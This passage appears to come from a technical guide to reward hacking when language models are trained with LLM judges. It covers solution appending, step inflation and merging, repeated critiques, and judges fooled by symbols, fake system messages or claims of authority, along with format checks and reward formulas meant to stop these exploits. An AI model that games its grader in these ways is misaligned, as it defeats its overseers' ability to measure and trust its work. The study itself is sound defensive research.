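After the failed run in *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su replaced the grading prompt. The old prompt was long, with worked examples for each grade and rules for typos, hedged answers, missing names and rounding. The new one gives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer in a few lines, and the judge must reply with one word on whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su has since trained many more policies with the new judge and has not seen reward hacking again.

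This is encouraging but weak evidence. Su also lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0, cut the output limit from ten tokens to four and reduced the possible grades from three to two, so any of these changes could be responsible. The exploit had also been rare, appearing in one of 12 runs. If each run under the old prompt had a one-in-12 chance of showing the exploit, it would take about 35 runs for the chance of never seeing it to fall below 5%. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were.

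A short prompt isn't enough to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' prompt for Qwen2.5-7B was also only a few lines long and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, but the policy still began exploiting the judge with "{" at step 40.

Su could test the new prompt without any training by having the new judge grade the original and reformatted answers from the first investigation. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether headings and bullet points still raise the score.

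## Writing a format check and attaching it to the reward

A judge can also misgrade a response that contains more than one answer. In runs described by Rahman and colleagues, the policy failed to solve the problem in the prompt, then added a different problem that it could solve, and the judge gave the whole response full marks. This exploit, called solution appending, ruined training with all three of their judges. They stopped it with three output-format rules that a few lines of code can check.

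### A solved problem after the failed one

The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, follows instructions poorly, so Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 113,000 maths problems with solutions written by a larger model. Each solution had its steps in step tags and its result in an answer tag, so the policy learned the layout before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 responses of up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of only 0.001.

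The three judges, introduced earlier, output a verdict only, step marks, or step marks with reasons. To create the judges' training data, Rahman and colleagues had a model write eight solutions per problem and a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times. They then combined the 16 checks of each step into a label.

The resulting judges did well on ProcessBench, a standard test of how well a model finds wrong steps in maths solutions. The two step-marking judges scored 67.5 and 65.7, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

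Without format rules, the reward from both step-marking judges reached the maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. The run with the verdict-only judge progressed smoothly until about step 400, so a 300-step pilot would have made that judge look safe. The run then suddenly collapsed, with accuracy falling to almost zero on MATH-500 (a set of 500 problems from MATH) and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

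In one published example, a woman called Aya walks 9 kilometres every morning and stops at a coffee shop. The problem gives her total time at two walking speeds and asks for the time in minutes at a third. The correct answer is 204. The policy set up the right equations and found the first speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gave that as its final answer. After the answer tag, it wrote a new exercise, multiplying a two-entry matrix by −1/2, solved it correctly, and then repeated the exercise. The judge gave the response a reward of 1.0.

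Rahman and colleagues conclude that the judge evaluated the appended problem instead of the real one. The judges' setup made this mistake easy. The verdict-only judge, for example, received the problem and the response, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The response contained two answers, the question didn't specify which one to judge, and the later one was correct. The judge also had no reference answer. The exploit would probably have worked less often if the judge could have compared the matrix with 204. The judges' training data may have contributed too, since it consisted of attempts at the stated problem and probably contained few responses with a second problem attached.

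Solution appending is more useful to the policy than solving the occasional problem by luck, because the policy can attach the same easy exercise to any response. Its reward then no longer depends on the difficulty of the prompt.

### Appended problems without a written verdict

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, had already reported the same behaviour with a very different reward. Their method rewards self-certainty instead of using a judge that writes. Self-certainty measures a model's confidence in a response by how far its next-token probabilities are from being spread evenly over its whole vocabulary, averaged over all the tokens in the response.

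In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model calculated this score. Around step 100, the policy began to append a problem it had already solved. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

Self-certainty is averaged over the tokens in a response, which helps explain why this works. Suppose a 400-token attempt at a hard problem has an average self-certainty of 12, and a 600-token solution to an easy one has an average of 20. Together they average 16.8, so including the easy problem raises the response's score without improving the attempt.

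Solution appending can therefore work even when the judge interprets the question correctly, if it scores the whole response and has no reliable way to identify which part answers the prompt. The team also had not required the policy in this experiment to follow a fixed format that separated its reasoning from its final answer, because the small models they used were poor at following instructions.

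To solve this, they calculated the score with the current policy instead of the frozen copy, and they saw no reward hacking after that. When Rahman and colleagues tried the method, the reward rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to give wrong answers confidently. Neither team reports testing format rules with this reward.

### Three rules in a few lines of code

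The three rules are exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. The reward is

$$R = F \times V$$

where F is 1 if the response follows all three rules and 0 if it breaks any of them, and V is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. A simple version of the check looks like this:

```
function format_ok(response):
    if count(response, ANSWER_START) != 1: return 0
    if count(response, ANSWER_END) != 1:   return 0
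    if count(response, BOX) != 1:          return 0
    if text after ANSWER_END is not blank: return 0
    return 1

function reward(problem, response):
    if format_ok(response) == 0: return 0
    return verdict(problem, response)
```

ANSWER_START and ANSWER_END stand for the tags around the answer section, and BOX stands for the LaTeX command that opens a box. The last test ignores spaces and line breaks because a correct response could otherwise lose its reward over a stray line break. The code runs the format check first and skips the call to the judge if a response fails, since the judge's verdict couldn't change the outcome.

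Here is how the check treats three possible responses to the problem about Aya, assuming that the judge accepts all of them:

| Response | Answer sections | Boxes | Text after the answer | F | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, 204 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, 2.5, then the matrix exercise | 1 | 2 | The exercise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution, 204, then "I hope this helps!" | 1 | 1 | The remark | 0 | 1 | 0 |

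The third response is correct but gets nothing, which is one of the costs of a strict check.

Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight responses to this problem. One is clean and correct, three have an appended exercise, one is correct with a closing remark, and three are clean but wrong. The judge accepts the first five and rejects the last three.

Without the check, five of the eight responses earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.72, while each honest failure gets an advantage of −1.21. Three of those five are exploits, so the update reinforces appending exercises more than solving the problem.

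With the check, only the clean, correct response earns a reward. Its advantage rises to 2.47, and the other seven responses each get −0.35. The honest failures no longer score lower than the exploits, and the policy has a strong incentive to produce more responses like the clean one.

### What each rule blocks

The ban on text after the answer stops the published version of the exploit, because the policy wrote the extra exercise after its answer section. The one-box limit would also stop it, because the exercise had its own boxed result.

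The box limit is more useful if the policy moves the extra exercise earlier. For example, the policy could solve both problems inside the answer section and box both results, which would leave nothing after the answer but produce two boxes. The limit also stops a policy from boxing several guesses to raise the chance that the judge accepts one.

Limiting the output to one answer section adds little if the code already checks for text after the first closing tag, as a strict version would, because that check catches any second answer section that follows. If the code checks only after the last closing tag, it must also count the sections to catch a policy that writes two complete solutions, each with its own answer section.

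Both counting rules also require an answer, so they block a response that is only "{" or "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues built a judge that lacked this requirement and accepted every answer that had no box. The policy exploited it from step 150, after about 300 accepted responses.

As stated, the rules don't require the box to be inside the answer section. A team should probably add that requirement so that the policy can't box one result in its reasoning and give another in the answer section. Even then, a correctly formatted response that solves a different problem would pass, as would one whose box contains only "{".

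Rahman and colleagues compared using all three rules with using none, but didn't test the rules individually, so their experiment can't show which are necessary. A team could get a partial answer without further training by running each rule on saved responses from a collapsed run and counting how many exploits it catches alone. That would show which rules stop the current exploit, but not which exploit the policy would learn next. To find that out, the team would have to train with different combinations of rules.

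### Results with the rules in place

With the rules, training no longer collapsed, and the best judge produced a better policy than an exact check against reference answers did. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks. The first column of results uses a single attempt per problem, with the policy always choosing its most likely next token. The second averages 16 sampled attempts per problem.

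| Training | One attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Exact check against reference answers | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Judge that marks steps | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Judge that marks steps and gives reasons | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The main comparison is 47.4% against 43.9%. Some of that margin is unreliable, because each AIME competition has only 30 problems and the single-attempt lead on each was one problem. The average of 16 attempts is steadier, and it shows a slightly larger lead of 3.7 points. The judge that marks steps without giving reasons ties with the exact check on one measure and trails it on the other.

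As a control, Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy with random rewards. Its accuracy stayed flat, so the gains did not come simply from more training.

Even with format rules, some judges train better policies than others. The policy averaged 41.1% across MATH-500 and the two AIME sets with the judge that gives reasons, 34.0% with the one that only marks steps and 33.5% with the one that gives only a verdict. The judge that gives reasons produced the best policy even though it had scored slightly lower than the one that only marks steps at finding errors on ProcessBench.

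The reward in all of these runs used only the final verdict and the format check. Rewards that also counted the step marks needed further rules.

### Multiplying by the check or adding a bonus

Many teams add a format reward to the main reward instead of multiplying the two:

$$R = V + bF$$

where b is the size of the bonus. *SPARK* (2026), for example, trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, and its reward is the sum of a format reward and a reward for faithfulness to the evidence.

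The two formulas can affect an exploit very differently. The table shows the advantages in the group of eight from the earlier example.

| Reward | Clean and correct | Appended exercise, or correct with a remark | Clean but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.72 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| Verdict plus bonus of 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.63 | −1.19 |
| Verdict plus bonus of 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Verdict plus bonus of 2 | 1.85 | −0.84 | 0.50 |
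| Verdict times check | 2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

A small bonus hardly helps. The appended exercise loses 0.2 points for its format but still gains a full point from the judge, so training continues to reinforce it. With a large bonus, such as b = 2, the policy gets more reward for a wrong answer in the right format than for fooling the judge in the wrong format, and training reinforces the wrong answers too.

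A bonus of exactly 1 gives the same advantages as multiplication in this group, but not in every group. Suppose the policy writes seven responses with no answer section and one correctly formatted response with a wrong answer, and the judge scores all eight as 0. The bonus gives the correctly formatted response an advantage of 2.47, whereas multiplication makes every reward zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

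This is the main argument for a bonus. It can teach a format to a policy that rarely follows it, whereas multiplication gives no reward for format alone. Suppose that only 2% of responses follow the rules and the judge accepts half of those. The chance that a group of 16 contains no rewarded response is then

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

so about 85% of groups would teach the policy nothing. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching the format through fine-tuning first. For a policy that already knows the format, multiplication is the safer choice, because no verdict can make up for a failed check.

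A format bonus is less risky when the main reward also depends on the format. *SPARK* compares the reference with an answer that code extracts from the answer field. A response without that field leaves nothing to extract, so it should lose the faithfulness reward as well as the bonus. If a judge reads the whole response instead, a response can break the format and still receive a favorable verdict.

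The same choice comes up with limits on length. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response above a fixed number of tokens, and DAPO, which subtracts more as a response gets longer. They also warn that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A format bonus is such a component, since the policy can earn it without solving anything, whereas multiplying the reward by the format check can only reduce it.

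A team can also prevent some violations instead of punishing them. Yang and colleagues describe constrained decoding, in which the program that samples the response blocks any token that would break a required structure. For the exploit here, the simplest version is to stop the response as soon as the policy closes its answer section, so that nothing can follow the answer.

In the group of eight, stopping there would remove both the appended exercises and the closing remark. Two responses would earn a reward, each with an advantage of 1.62, and the six wrong ones would each get −0.54. The correct response with the closing remark would keep the reward that the format check would have removed. But the policy wouldn't learn to stop by itself, so anyone using it later would need the same stopping rule. The team would also still need the other two rules, because the policy could put a second problem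 before the closing tag.

### Bans for open-ended answers

Most of these rules don't apply to medical advice or essays, which have no single result to put in a box. A team can still ban particular features, such as praise for the response itself, but it usually needs a language model to check for them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that rubrics tend to give such bans little weight.

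How a ban affects the score matters as much as how a format check does. Suppose a rubric for a clinical case gives one point for each useful item and subtracts three points for a needless, risky test. A response can include the test and earn those points back with three more useful items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids this by grouping the criteria into a few dimensions and ending the description of each with what it calls a failure clause. This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail that dimension. To get credit for a dimension, the response must also meet all of its criteria.

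This works like multiplying by a format check, but only within a dimension. Rewards still add up across dimensions, so a response that fails one can make up for it on another. The judge also applies the failure clause itself and returns one verdict per dimension. No code enforces the rule afterwards, so if the judge misses the risky test, the response keeps its credit.

Vague bans are hard to apply consistently. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes detailed instructions for writing them, which treat an answer as a series of small units. Each ban names a kind of content and one thing that such a unit should not do. The grader has to be able to check it on that unit alone, except when the ban is on repetition. The instructions also say to:

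- ban only faults that actually appear in units that earned no credit for their content;
- put one fault in each ban;
- leave out bans on the point a unit makes, because a separate rubric covers what the answer should contain.

The last instruction keeps a ban on padding from penalizing relevant content. The first has a drawback for training, because a ban written from existing answers can't cover faults the policy hasn't shown yet.

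Format rewards can also protect a rubric that the policy writes itself. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes a list of criteria before its answer, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer meets them. The policy could easily earn this part by writing a few trivial criteria, so the paper adds a format reward. It also adds a reward based on a separate rubric that the policy doesn't write.

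### A style check for agents

Code can check more of what an agent does, because many of its actions are structured. *Gaia2* tests agents in a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes the phone's state against a list of correct actions. Code checks the order and timing of the actions and the parts that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges only free text, such as the wording of a message.

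This division made the verifier much more accurate than a judge alone. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. But the attempts came from agents built on various existing models, so the test did not measure whether the verifier would remain accurate in training.

During training, an early version of the format check accepted the code-filled messages mentioned earlier. They appeared in search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message to the user, so the reward depended almost entirely on the language model's rating of that message.

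In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it could now count the events and introduced its result with a bold heading. It then put long, nested template code, with conditions about attendees and counts, where the name should have been. The judge accepted the message even though it didn't name anyone.

A rule against template code would have blocked this message, but the agent could have switched to another kind of code. The team's style check is more general because it isn't written for any particular task. *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiments, describes the check the same way.

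The style check also relies on a language model's judgement, so it is less certain than counting tags. But to pass, a message has to look like a proper reply as well as seem to match the correct answer, and text that confuses the judge on one of these may fail on the other. Neither report gives the wording of the check, how often the exploit occurred before it, or how many training runs the team completed afterwards.

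## Rewarding steps without inviting padding or merging

The three format rules cover the answer section, the box and any text after the answer, but they do not limit how many steps the policy divides its reasoning into. This is harmless while the reward depends only on the verdict. If the reward also depends on how many steps the judge marks as correct, the policy can raise its reward by splitting or joining steps without improving the mathematics.

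Teams reward individual steps because a single verdict on the whole solution carries little information. A solution with nine sound steps and an error in the tenth earns the same 0 as nonsense, and GRPO discourages all ten steps equally. Rahman and colleagues tried three ways of adding marks for individual steps to the reward, each using the judge that writes a reason for every mark. Two led to step inflation (needless extra steps), and the third led to step merging (a whole solution packed into one step).

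### Padding a failed solution

The first formula, the step-augmented reward, adds the share of correct steps to the verdict:

$$R = F\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,V\right)$$

Here n is the number of steps and k is the number the judge marks correct. F and V are the format check and the verdict, as before.

A correctly formatted solution scores at least 0.6 if the judge accepts it and at most 0.4 if the judge rejects it, so padding cannot raise a rejected solution above an accepted one. But on a hard problem the judge may reject every response in the group, and then only the step marks determine the advantages.

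Suppose four solutions to one problem all fail. Three have five steps, one of them wrong, so their share of correct steps is 0.8 and their reward is 0.32. The fourth makes the same mistake but spreads its correct work over 19 small steps. Its share is 19/20, or 0.95, and its reward is 0.38. The padded failure gets an advantage of 1.5, and the other three get −0.5 each. (Dividing by the full group size in the standard deviation gives 1.7 and −0.6.)

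If the reward depended only on the verdict, a correct solution grouped with three failures would also get 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a 0.06 difference in reward the same weight as the difference between right and wrong.

If one of the unpadded solutions had been fully correct, the padded failure would have received −0.38 and the other two solutions −0.56, so training would still have discouraged the padded failure. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on problems where every solution gets the same verdict.

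In Rahman and colleagues' run, the average number of steps and the training reward rose together, and accuracy ended up lower than with any of their other formulas. They show two solutions to the problem of finding the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but the later one takes nine steps to do what the earlier one did in two.

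The longer solution also contains a mistake that the shorter one avoids. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then discards it. If the judge marks that step as wrong, the policy's reward falls by 0.4/39, or about 0.010. The same mistake in a 19-step solution would lower it by about 0.021.

### Merging a solution into one step

The second formula, the global step-reward, comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a policy and its judge together. Each step earns 1/K if the judge marks it correct and −1/K if not, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Dividing by K is meant to remove any incentive for a particular number of steps. Ten correct steps earn a tenth each, for the same total as one correct step.

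However, the next part of the calculation brings the incentive back. It pools the step rewards from every solution in the group, and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each token then gets the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones:

$$A_{\text{step}} = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where k is now the number of the token's step, and c_j is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. Rahman and colleagues combined this with the ordinary advantage from the verdict:

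$$A = 0.8\,A_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,A_{\text{step}}$$

Suppose the group has four correct solutions, three with ten steps each and one that merges everything into a single step. The pool then contains one reward of 1 and thirty of 0.1, with a mean of 0.129 and a sample standard deviation of 0.162. The single step gets a normalised reward of 5.4 (5.5 with the population standard deviation). Each step of a ten-step solution gets −0.18, which adds up to −1.8 at the first token. All four verdicts are the same, so A_verdict is zero, and the combined advantages are 1.08 for the merged solution and −0.36 at the start of the others. Training therefore discourages three correct solutions because they split their reasoning into several steps.

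The cause is that the calculation subtracts the mean once per step. At the first token of a solution, the sum works out as

$$A_{\text{step}} = \frac{S - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

where S is the total of the solution's step rewards, which is 1 if every step is correct. When the judge marks most steps as correct, μ is positive and every extra step lowers the advantage. When it marks most steps as wrong, μ is negative and extra steps raise the advantage, so the same formula can also encourage padding.

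In Rahman and colleagues' run, the policy switched to single-step solutions after some initial training. The judge still tried to read several steps inside the single pair of tags, but it typically marked the first of them as correct, and the policy kept receiving positive advantages. A solution that starts well and then goes wrong can apparently earn the full step reward this way.

The step part can have a larger effect than its weight of 0.2 suggests. Suppose the merged solution in the example fails while the three ten-step solutions are correct. The verdict alone would give −1.5 to the failed solution and 0.5 to each correct one. In the combined advantage, the failed solution gets −0.12 and the first token of a correct solution gets 0.04, so the step part cancels nine-tenths of the penalty for failing.

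*RL Tango* nevertheless reports large gains with this formula. Its policy averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained only with an exact check of the answer. Several differences may have protected it:

- The outcome part of the reward came from reference answers, so fooling the judge could not affect it.
- The weight of the step part started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. Rahman and colleagues kept it at 0.2.
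- The judge went on learning, and lost reward if the number of its marks didn't match the number of steps.

No experiment tests these differences separately, but one test in *RL Tango* suggests that the third matters. On a simple task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, a small policy trained with a frozen judge made no progress for 20 steps. It ended up performing worse than a policy trained without a judge.

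A team with a frozen judge can still use code to compare the number of marks with the number of step tags, and withhold the step reward if they differ. This would catch a merged solution whenever the judge returns several marks for one pair of tags.

### Removing credit from steps that don't deserve it

The third formula, selective advantage, doesn't add a reward for steps. It starts from the advantage A that the verdict gives the whole solution, then removes it from some steps:

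| Solution's advantage | Step marked correct | Step marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or positive | Keeps A | Gets 0 |
| Negative | Gets 0 | Keeps A |

Training therefore doesn't reinforce wrong steps in successful solutions or discourage correct steps in failed ones. If a failed ten-step solution has an advantage of −0.35 and the judge finds three wrong steps, training discourages only those three.

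The number of steps grew throughout training, and so did the reward, even though padding would seem pointless when step marks can never raise the verdict. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge struggles with long solutions and marks few of their steps as wrong, so most steps keep their advantage and the selection has little effect.

This explanation fits successful solutions, but in failed ones a missed error has the opposite effect, because a step that the judge marks as correct loses its negative advantage. If the failed solution above grows to 40 steps of equal length and the judge still finds only three wrong, the share of its text that training discourages falls from 30% to 7.5%. The policy therefore avoids nearly all the penalty when a long solution fails, while still receiving nearly all the credit when one succeeds.

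Longer solutions may also be more likely to pass the judge. The reward in this scheme comes only from the verdict and the format check, so for it to rise as solutions got longer, the judge must have accepted more of them. Some of the longer solutions may have been better, but a judge that misses wrong steps in long solutions will probably also accept more wrong answers.

Rahman and colleagues describe this inflation as a problem of selective advantage without a step penalty, and the merging as a problem of the global step-reward without one. The accuracies they report, averaged over MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, are presumably from runs with the penalties:

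| Reward | Exploit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format check | None reported with the format rules | 41.1 |
| Step-augmented | Step inflation | Lowest of the four |
| Global step-reward | Step merging, if there is no penalty | 41.2 |
| Selective advantage | Step inflation, if there is no penalty | 44.0 |

Selective advantage scored best, but its lead of 2.9 points is weak evidence. If the policy attempts each problem once, a single AIME problem changes this average by 1.1 points. In the paper's main results, the policy trained on the verdict and format check also averages 45.1% on the same three tests, so the choice of checkpoint or evaluation method can apparently change the score by more than selective advantage raised it.

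### Designing a step penalty

Neither the published formula for selective advantage nor the one in *RL Tango* includes a penalty term, so a team that wants one has to design its own. The step-augmented reward shows why a simple penalty isn't enough.

If a solution has n steps, m of them wrong, adding one more correct step raises its reward by

$$\frac{0.4\,m}{n(n+1)}$$

In a solution with one wrong step, adding a padding step raises the reward by 0.013 if the solution has five steps, but by less than 0.001 if it has 20. A flat penalty of 0.001 per step would therefore cancel the gain from padding at about 20 steps. With three wrong steps, padding would still increase the reward until the solution had about 34 steps.

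The flat penalty also encourages the policy to merge a solution with no wrong steps into a single step, because each extra step incurs the penalty and adds no reward. To avoid this, the penalty could apply only to steps beyond the normal number for the problem.

The team should set a step limit for each problem before training, based on the starting policy's solutions. If the limit were based on the current group's average instead, all the responses could become longer together without triggering the penalty. A single limit for all problems would penalise solutions to hard problems that need more steps.

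### Leaving out the doubtful steps

A reward based on steps can also make a policy omit reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer by guessing or skipping part of the argument. A 32-billion-parameter judge model classified 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from three language models as flawed in this way.

One reward equaled the proportion of correct steps before the first error that the judge detected. The policy trained on it learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and skip the uncertain ones. It improved faster than the baseline early in training, then stalled.

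Suppose a solution has ten steps and goes wrong at the sixth. Five of the ten steps come before the error, so the reward is 0.5. If the policy leaves out the doubtful step and states what follows from it, the judge may find no error and give the full reward, even though the shorter response has a gap in its argument. With the step-augmented reward, the policy instead hid a mistake among many correct steps.

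Ding and colleagues replaced this with a reward that ignores the number of steps:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 1 |
| Correct answer, flaw found in the reasoning | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 |

Under GRPO, the effect of the middle value changes during training. While wrong answers outnumber fully correct ones, the mean reward is below 0, so a flawed solution still gets a positive advantage. Once fully correct answers are in the majority, its advantage becomes negative. A weak policy can therefore learn from lucky or incomplete solutions at first, and training discourages them later.

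The share of flawed solutions fell with this reward, and a manual check supported the result. Accuracy on AIME and GPQA-Diamond rose without longer responses, and training took less than 20% more time. The policy can't earn partial credit by changing the number of steps, but it could still avoid the penalty by leaving out a risky step. The scheme also needs a reference answer.

### Writing too many critiques, then repeating them

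The same weakness appears when the policy is itself learning to judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses and choose the better one. Even leading models often chose correctly but gave bad reasons, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones.

They first measured this resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. In a test on 49 labelled examples, recall had been the most accurate measure they tried, though it beat the next best by only one example. In training, the model raised its recall by writing too many critiques, and its reward went up while its benchmark scores got worse.

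Recall does not penalize irrelevant points. If a person made four points and the model makes 20 that include all four, its recall is a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. The model's 20 points would have a precision of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33.

This worked for a while. In longer runs, the reward for the model's critiques kept rising, but the model began to repeat identical critiques, its outputs became extremely long, and it chose the better response less often.

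Repetition can raise an F1 score if the grader counts every copy as a new match. Suppose the model makes four points, two of which match the person's four points. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model repeats one of the matching points six more times, eight of its ten points match. Precision rises to 0.8 and recall stays at 0.5, so F1 rises to 0.62, although the model has said nothing new. The reward in this experiment was 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the repetition would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

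To stop this, Wang and colleagues changed the grading prompt so that the grader first checks for repeated arguments. They also gave the critique reward only when the model chose the right response. Removing that condition lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 64.8% to 62.8%.

The same condition would help with the step-augmented reward. If the code multiplied the step share by the verdict, the four failed solutions in the earlier example would all earn 0, and padding them would gain nothing. The policy could still pad solutions the judge accepts, and if the judge accepts a wrong answer, the step share would add to the false reward. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this version.

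### Checking a formula before training

A reward that divides by a number is easier to exploit when the policy controls that number. Ding and colleagues safely used a similar ratio to train their judge to find the first error in a solution. They penalised the judge by the distance between its guess and the true position, divided by the number of steps in the solution. The judge couldn't reduce the penalty by adding steps, because another model had already written the solution.

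However, a fixed denominator is not enough to prevent padding. Recall was divided by the length of the human critic's list, which was also fixed, and the model still raised its recall by writing more. The reward also has to penalise irrelevant or repeated material, so the grader has to be able to recognise it.

A team can look for these problems without training a policy. It takes several hundred saved solutions, both correct and failed, and makes altered copies of each:

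1. In the first copy, code joins neighbouring steps and changes nothing else.
2. In the second, code gives each sentence its own step.
3. In the third, a few true but useless steps appear before the answer.
4. In the fourth, one correct step appears several times.

The judge grades the original solutions and the altered copies, and the team calculates each copy's advantage when it replaces the original in its group. The reward alone would not reveal the flaw in the global step-reward, because ten correct steps and one correct step earn the same total until normalisation. The judge's marks also vary between readings, so the team should grade the originals twice and compare that variation with the differences between originals and copies. If one kind of copy consistently gets a higher advantage than the original, the policy can gain by making the same change.

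A formula that fails this test may not be worth repairing, because in Rahman and colleagues' comparison, the global step-reward did no better than the verdict with a format check.

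## What format rules leave open and what they cost

A format rule can stop an exploit without making the judge more robust, so the policy can still earn reward by exploiting the judge's other weaknesses. The rule also rejects some correct answers and can make training slower or less stable.

### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard problems, adding a detector that gave zero reward to any response consisting mainly of one chosen pattern. The judge graded all other responses as before. All four policies still exploited the judge.

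In two of the runs, the detector blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which exploit came first, because the policy had started with a different pattern in the original run too. In the other two runs, the detector blocked the original first exploit. The policy then exploited another pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every 10 steps, so these delays equal one or two testing intervals.

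Their timing formula shows why the delay is so short. The formula uses each pattern's exposure, which is the average number of rewarded samples of that pattern per training step. Suppose the two leading patterns have exposures of 5 and 4. The formula predicts that the first would take over at about step 53. Without competition, the second would take over at about step 67, so blocking the first delays a takeover by about 14 steps. To delay it much longer, a team would have to block every pattern with a high exposure.

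Exposure correctly predicted the new first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the judge, it predicted a fake system message, but that pattern never spread. The judge accepted fake system messages 30% of the time and the starting policy's responses 26% of the time overall, so a fake system message received only slightly more reward on average than a typical response. The policy instead exploited claims of authority, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. By the formula for average advantage, each sampled claim of authority had almost nine times the advantage of a fake system message.

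These four runs probably understate how well blocking would work in practice. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 patterns in each starting policy, so a replacement was always available. A policy that rarely produces any other exploit might need much longer to find one.

### Banning a pattern or requiring a structure

The detector in these runs bans a whole family of known exploits, such as all responses made up mainly of symbols, but has no effect on the other 13 families. A format check instead lists what a response must contain and rejects everything else, including exploits that nobody has thought of.

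None of the 14 strings planted in this experiment contains a boxed answer, and the detectors never count a response with a non-empty box as an exploit. A single rule requiring a non-empty box would therefore have removed the reward from all 14 families. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy under such a rule, so their runs can't show what the policy would have exploited next.

Rahman and colleagues provide the direct evidence for requiring structure. Their training collapsed with all three judges until they required one answer section, one box and nothing after the answer. This is stronger evidence than a short delay in collapse, because the resulting policies also scored well on benchmarks. But the evidence covers only one policy, one main exploit and three related judges.

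### What still passes a structural check

The simplest way around a box requirement is to put the exploit in the box. If code extracts the contents of the box for the judge, the judge receives the same text from a boxed "True" as from a bare "True", so it should accept both equally often. The only difference is that the policy now has to produce the whole structure around the word. This may be rare at first, but a policy that has learned the format already writes everything the exploit needs except the word itself.

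No run described here shows a policy making this exact change. The nearest case is the collapsed run by Huang and colleagues, where the judge received only an extracted answer and the policy still succeeded with "{" and gibberish. Lyu and colleagues' detectors would also miss a boxed exploit, because they treat any response with a non-empty box as an ordinary attempt, but their hidden answer checker would still mark it wrong.

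A team could restrict what the box may contain. Requiring at least one digit would block "True" and "Thought process:", but it would also reject correct answers such as "x + y", "no" or "B", and accept random characters that include a digit. Requiring a whole number would be safer on problems with whole-number answers, but ordinary code can compare those answers with the reference, so the team hardly needs a judge for them.

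A response can also meet all three of Rahman and colleagues' rules while solving the wrong problem. In their published example, the policy gave a wrong answer about Aya's walk and then multiplied a matrix. If it had instead left out the walk, solved the matrix exercise inside the answer section and boxed that result, the response would have had one answer section, one box and no text afterwards. Counting tags can't reveal that the solution belongs to a different problem, so the judge would have to detect it.

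The judge may or may not detect the mismatch. It might do so more easily when the response never mentions Aya, especially if it has a reference answer. Rahman and colleagues' policies don't seem to have learned this exploit, since a policy that regularly swapped problems would have failed the benchmarks.

Persuasive layout would also pass the format check, because none of the three rules restricts headings, bullet points or confident language inside the solution. If the judge reads the whole response, the kind of formatting that misled GPT-4o in Su's run could still raise the score. Su didn't test a format check, so this is an inference from what the rules cover.

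There is direct evidence that a format check can fail to stop a policy from padding its solutions with extra steps. The policy that did this was subject to the check, and its 39-step solution followed the required format.

### Correct answers lost to strict parsing

A format check rejects a correct answer that lacks the required structure, and a rule-based checker can reject a correctly structured one because it doesn't recognise the notation. Huang and colleagues measured recall, the share of correct answers accepted, for three rule-based checkers. The table gives their results in per cent for answers written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length. The first four datasets contain maths problems, and WebInstruct-Verified covers science and other subjects.

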